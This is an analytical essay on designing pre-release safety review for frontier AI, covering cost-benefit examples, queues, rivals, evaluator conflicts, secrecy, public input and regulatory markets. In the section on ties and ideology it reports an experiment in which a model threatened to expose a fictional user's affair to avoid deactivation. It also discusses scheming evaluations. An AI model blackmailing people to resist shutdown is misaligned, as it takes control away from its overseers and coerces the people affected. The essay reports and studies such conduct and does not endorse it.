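In an invented example, 2% of projects are unsafe. An unsafe project causes a loss of 1,000, a safe one brings a benefit of 50, and the delay from review causes a loss of 5 per project. The review body wrongly stops 10% of safe projects. If it catches 70% of unsafe ones, the average gain is 4.1 per project. It breaks even if it catches just under half, and people would be better off without it if it catches only 40%.

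| Review arrangement | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, catches 70% | 14 | 4.9 | 5 | 4.1 |
| One reviewer, catches 40% | 8 | 4.9 | 5 | −1.9 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 70%, either can veto | 18.2 | 9.3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 70%, both must object | 9.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.3 |

A second reviewer with its own veto raises the share of unsafe projects caught to 91%, but also raises the share of safe projects wrongly stopped to 19%. The gain is slightly smaller than with one reviewer. If both must object, they catch only 49% of unsafe projects but hardly ever stop a safe one. These figures assume that the two work at the same time and make independent mistakes. Reviewers who rely on the same company data will share many mistakes, so adding a second would make less difference.

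Review may also change how developers behave. If they grow careless because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes, p might rise from 2% to 3%. Without review, the average project at 2% is worth 49 − 20 = 29. At 3% with one good reviewer, it is worth 43.65 − 9 − 5 = 29.65, so the gain from review falls to about 0.65. But developers who fear a veto might fix more faults before the review, as the worst polluters in Gujarat reduced their pollution once auditors began to report honestly. If p fell to 1%, the gain would be about 7.6.

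All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure the most important ones. A body rarely learns whether a project it stopped was unsafe, and it may discover only after a disaster that it approved an unsafe one. Planting flaws would let a body estimate s, but only for the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results predict much about how a model behaves outside the test.

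Estimates of p and L are even less certain. Worried and sceptical forecasters' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI have differed by a factor of more than 160. In the example, a body that catches 70% of unsafe projects produces a gain of about 60 per project if p is 10%, and a loss of about 9 if p is 0.1%. People who agree on how competent a review body is can therefore still disagree about whether to have one.

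The formula also assumes that the body either stops a project or lets it through. A real body could ask for a better filter instead. If a safe project loses only a fifth of its value when the body wrongly objects to it, the gain rises from 4.1 to about 8.

### Queues and rivals

The best-known critic of review before release is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until May 2026 and now co-chairs his council of advisers on science and technology. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls the proposed American regulator "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where American drivers wait for their licences. He expects the queue for testing models to slow American companies down badly.

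Queues can grow quickly as reviewers get busier. In the simplest textbook model, where submissions arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If reviews take four weeks on average and the reviewer is busy half the time, a developer waits an average of four weeks before the review starts. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 36 weeks. A review body can avoid long waits by employing more people than it usually needs. That is probably cheap compared with holding up a frontier model, but a legislature looking for savings may not want to pay for idle reviewers.

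Sacks also thinks China would win. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he used the success of a Chinese model in July to argue against approval gates, five weeks after Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. An American regulator cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. Suppose that whenever the body stops an unsafe project, there is a 30% chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway. The harm prevented then falls from 14 to 9.8, which turns the gain of 4.1 into a small loss.

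This is a serious objection, but its force depends on how long the review takes and how far behind the rivals are. A one-month review matters much more if the nearest careless rival is six weeks behind than if it is a year behind. A company whose release is vetoed can still use the model in its own research, so it may lose sales without losing its technical lead. The objection applies much more strongly to Yampolskiy's original proposal, which would have stopped the research itself.

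*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard that requires generative AI models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of those they should answer. The standard therefore limits both unsafe answers and needless refusals, much as a good review body would. However, the rules also require developers to uphold "core socialist values", so they are weak evidence that China would delay a model because it might help someone make a virus.

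Sacks's own advice to OpenAI and Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the objection. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he wrote that if their unreleased models are so dangerous, they should "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for regulation. If the two leading companies can slow down voluntarily, they can probably withstand the delay of a short review. Sacks could reply that a company can end a voluntary slowdown as soon as a rival catches up, but a regulator might not let it end a mandatory one. To address this, every order to stop a project could expire after a month or two unless the review body renews it and gives its reasons.

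### Relying on one body

If a single body reviews every project, its mistakes affect every developer. Suppose five companies each submit a model with the same hidden fault, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. A single body that applies the same test to all five has a 30% chance of letting them all through. If five independent reviewers each checked one model, they would almost never all miss the fault. But there is an 83% chance that at least one would miss it, so the single body is safer if one bad release is enough for a disaster.

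If the independent reviewers instead tell one another what they find, the fault goes unnoticed only when all five miss it, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Sharing findings therefore matters more than the number of reviewers.

The risk of wrongly stopping safe projects is a stronger reason to worry about a single body. If it has a 10% chance of adopting a mistaken standard that rules out a useful kind of model, that is also the chance that nobody gets to use one. If five independent reviewers each have the same 10% chance, the chance that all of them make this mistake is 1 in 100,000. A single body is also easier for a government to use to punish a company for other reasons. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* mentions critics who fear that the administration would misuse any licensing regime. A law could reduce this risk by listing the grounds for a veto and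 letting companies appeal to a court, although a year-long appeal is little help to a developer whose model will be out of date in six months.

### Ties and ideology among evaluators

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to the work.

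They are probably right about the skills. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might leave reviewers who catch 40% of unsafe projects instead of 70%, which in the example is worse than no review. But a skilled reviewer who goes easy on former colleagues may not catch many either. It seems better to keep such people, bar them from cases that involve a spouse or a recent employer, and have somebody without those ties recheck a sample of their work, since rerunning a test takes less expertise than designing one.

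The ideological charge is that evaluators share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation. Many of its members fear that AI will cause human extinction. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials' doubts about the evaluators' leanings had threatened to make outside review unacceptable to Trump, and that Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". According to the Italian article *David Sacks attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026), Sacks also says that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff, and that evaluators with deep access could be used to police smaller competitors.

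The complaint about the science has some support from within the field. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, which itself tests models, criticised research on "scheming", meaning a model's secret pursuit of goals that its developers do not want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated their results. In one Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid deactivation. Most news coverage did not mention that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly.

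The researchers reply that extreme examples help to identify real dangers, even if they don't prove that a model will misbehave in ordinary use. This is a good defence of such experiments as warnings. But a review body has to know how often something will happen, which an experiment designed to produce the worst case cannot measure.

"Pseudoscience" is still much too strong a word for the field as a whole. The laboratory trial with novices used random assignment and a control group, and it found less benefit from AI than most forecasters had expected. People who only wanted to frighten the public would have had little reason to publish that result.

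A shared outlook could still affect which dangers evaluators look for and how they interpret unclear results, so their agreement is weaker evidence. A review body could recruit some sceptics and ask everyone to write down, before a test, what result would change their mind. This would give each side a record of predictions.

Sacks has interests too, since his past investments include SpaceX, which is now a frontier developer, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that critics of the campaign against effective altruism think the campaign distracts from growing public concern about AI. But Sacks is open to some review. In September he called audit standards a good idea as long as the auditors are truly independent of AI companies, according to 凤凰网's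 *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview. Many of the people he criticises hold a similar view.

### What a pass is worth

A certificate can make people trust a model more than they should. In the example with one good reviewer, review lowers the share of unsafe projects from 2% to about 0.7% among those that pass. But a customer who reads "certified" as "safe" may give the model access to systems they would otherwise have withheld. If this extra access made an unsafe release about 70% more damaging, the gain from review would disappear.

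Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim general abilities such as reasoning. A review body could make the same mistake about safety if it tested whether a model refuses a few hundred dangerous questions and then called the model secure against misuse.

However, people already trust models that nobody outside the company has reviewed, so some false confidence would exist anyway. The body could reduce it by certifying only that, for example, a particular version with a particular filter passed certain tests in November. That statement is harder to misread than a seal of approval, and it could expire when the company changes the model or the filter. The body should probably also publish how many planted flaws its reviewers missed, though few regulators would want to.

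### Secrecy

Reviewers have to keep some of their tests secret, but secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the reviewers are good at their job. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its safety reports and has no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics will influence the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Without published reports, outsiders cannot check who is right.

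*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the government's secret framework for reviewing models and received 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The nonprofit's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that secret criteria invite corruption and lead to mistakes that openness would have prevented. The second argument applies even to an honest regulator. Outsiders found errors in the early thinking about many of the technologies that experts misjudged, but only because they could see the reasoning.

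Companies' secrecy can also limit what reviewers learn. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and reviewers will miss more if staff are afraid to talk to them.

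A review body could keep its test questions secret and still publish its criteria, how many projects it stopped, and how long each review took. It could release full reports once a model was obsolete. People could then estimate D fairly well and would have at least some evidence about s and f.

### Who should decide how much risk to accept

In *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1995) argues that the public should have a say in how experts estimate risks, as well as in what to do about them. She gives four reasons. When the evidence runs out, experts have to choose how to proceed, and that choice is a policy question. The public bears the consequences. Risks also raise questions about consent, fairness and future generations, which no scientific specialty covers. Finally, applied science serves goals that a democracy should set.

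Her best example is the American government's 1992 study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste. The assessors had to call the site suitable unless they could prove it was not. The study's reviewers had unanimously warned that some geological uncertainties could not be quantified. The people who wrote that rule had largely decided the outcome before the scientists began. An AI review body that had to approve every model not proven dangerous would be in the same position.

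Shrader-Frechette wants the public to help choose "default options", not to make scientific judgements. Default options are rules for what experts should assume when they do not know. One such rule covers whether to worry more about missing a real danger or about raising a false alarm. She would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger, although scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms.

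Suppose a stricter standard in the example raised the share of unsafe projects caught from 70% to 80%, and the share of safe ones wrongly stopped from 10% to 20%. The stricter standard would reduce the gain from 4.1 to 1.2 if an unsafe project causes a loss of 1,000, but increase it from 32.1 to 33.2 if the loss is 3,000. The better standard therefore depends on how heavily people weigh a disaster against delayed medicines.

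The case for leaving more to specialists is that non-specialists can't tell which expert is right. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) discusses a dispute about COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. A British advisory committee recommended against them because their safety was uncertain, while the American public health agency recommended them. Watson thinks non-specialists should suspend judgement when experts disagree about facts like these. Letting a group of vaccine opponents break the tie would make no sense.

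But the British government authorised the vaccine anyway, partly because isolation rules were disrupting schools. Watson sees this as a different kind of disagreement, since the committee was weighing medical risks and the government was weighing those risks against other things. Similarly, a surgeon may know that an operation would reduce a patient's pain, but the patient can better judge whether the relief is worth six months without seeing the grandchildren.

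Watson and Shrader-Frechette therefore agree about much of this. They would probably disagree about how easily one can separate facts from values, and one of Watson's own examples supports Shrader-Frechette's view. Soil toxicologists in the United States and Europe set different limits for contaminated soil, although many of them had trained at the same institutes. Their disagreement looked factual but was about the burden of proof. The Americans expected proof that soil was harmful before regulating it, and the Europeans expected proof that it was safe.

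Specialists are at least more used to very small probabilities. The public's estimates of extinction risk changed a lot with the form of the question, so a legislature that set a limit of one in a million might not have meant anything very different from one in a thousand.

Polls show that people want review, but they don't show how much people would give up for it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) cites a survey in which about three quarters of Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. Developers have not done much to find out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

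A citizens' panel, in which ordinary people hear from specialists for several days before they decide, could answer a more useful question than a poll can. Its members could be asked how many safe models they would delay by a month to stop one that would help somebody make a virus. They should see the probabilities in several forms, and hear from both people who would benefit from the delayed models and people worried about the virus. Their answer would still depend partly on who chose the speakers.

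### Choosing between designs

Most proposals for a review body differ in how much power it has, who runs it and who sits on it. Another option is to skip review before release and make developers pay for the harm they cause.

| Choice | Likely advantage | Likely disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Advice instead of a veto | Less delay and fewer safe projects stopped | Careless developers can ignore it |
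| Competing private reviewers instead of a public regulator | More money, specialists and new methods | Pressure to please clients |
| Mixed membership instead of specialists only | More legitimate decisions about acceptable risk | Less technical skill |
| Liability instead of review | No queue before release | Little deterrence when the damage exceeds what a company can pay |

An advisory body can do almost as well as one with a veto if developers listen. In the example, suppose the delay from advice causes a loss of only 1, because the release does not have to wait for it. Advice would then match the veto's gain of 4.1 if developers followed about 56% of the body's objections, right or wrong. But the developers most likely to ignore advice are probably also the most likely to have an unsafe project. NASA's managers had access to much better estimates of the Shuttle's risk than their own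 but did not use them. A body could start with advice and, in the few cases where a developer refused to listen, have the power to impose a short delay so that a court or minister could decide.

Hadfield and Clark make the most detailed case for private reviewers. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the reviewers' customers. They think governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly, and that standards written by industry aren't under democratic control. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer has to hire one, and the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They set rules, test models and can fine their clients. The government checks the regulators' results and can take away their licences.

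To keep models from helping terrorists make biological weapons, the government would first announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies based on whether their tests justified high confidence that a model gave terrorists no extra help. The group would keep checking the companies and replace this general standard with more specific ones as it learned more.

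The plan therefore still needs an expert panel, but the panel judges testers instead of models. That may well be easier, because the panel can check the testers by planting flaws for them to find. Hadfield and Clark also argue that private companies would invest more in new testing methods than a government would, and that one testing company could hold licences in many countries. A developer could then satisfy several governments with one set of tests, even if the governments had different standards.

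It is less clear that the plan suits frontier AI. Checking outcomes works for self-driving cars because a government can count accidents, but it would learn almost nothing for decades from counting biological attacks. Hadfield and Clark also concede that competition between private regulators is hard to sustain when there are only two or three companies to regulate. Frontier AI has about five. They hope that overseeing five or ten private regulators would be easier than overseeing a thousand companies, but in frontier AI there might be more regulators than companies.

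In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects competing reviewers to offer the minimum that the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Scholl compares them to credit rating agencies, which the government had also certified. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency would not give the top rating. Hadfield and Clark cite the same failure as a warning, but think strict government oversight could prevent a repeat.

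Scholl argues that assigning reviewers at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. This seems only partly right, because a government could assign reviewers at random and pay more to those who found more planted flaws. Reviewers would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing clients. The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment with pay for accuracy.

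California has taken a step towards private review. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

A public regulator avoids that problem but needs enough money. AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Continuously monitoring one developer might cost several million dollars a year, so the American centre could afford to watch perhaps two or three closely. The government could charge developers for the remaining cost without letting them choose their reviewer.

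Sacks prefers liability to either kind of reviewer. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe's strict new product liability rules start on December 9. Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and companies don't have to queue for review. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability gives a company worth $1 trillion a reason to care about only a tenth of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. Liability therefore suits frequent, moderate harms, such as those from faulty software, much better than rare catastrophes. A country could use liability for the moderate harms and review for the catastrophes.

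Who should sit on a review body depends on which part of the judgement it makes. A panel of specialists is better at deciding whether a test was sound or estimating how likely a model is to help an attacker. A mixed body has a better claim to decide how many safe projects to delay for each dangerous one it stops. If it sets that standard before anyone submits a model, its members will find it harder to bend the rule for a company they like. The specialists can then apply the standard to each model, and return the standard to the mixed body for review when it doesn't fit a new kind of model.
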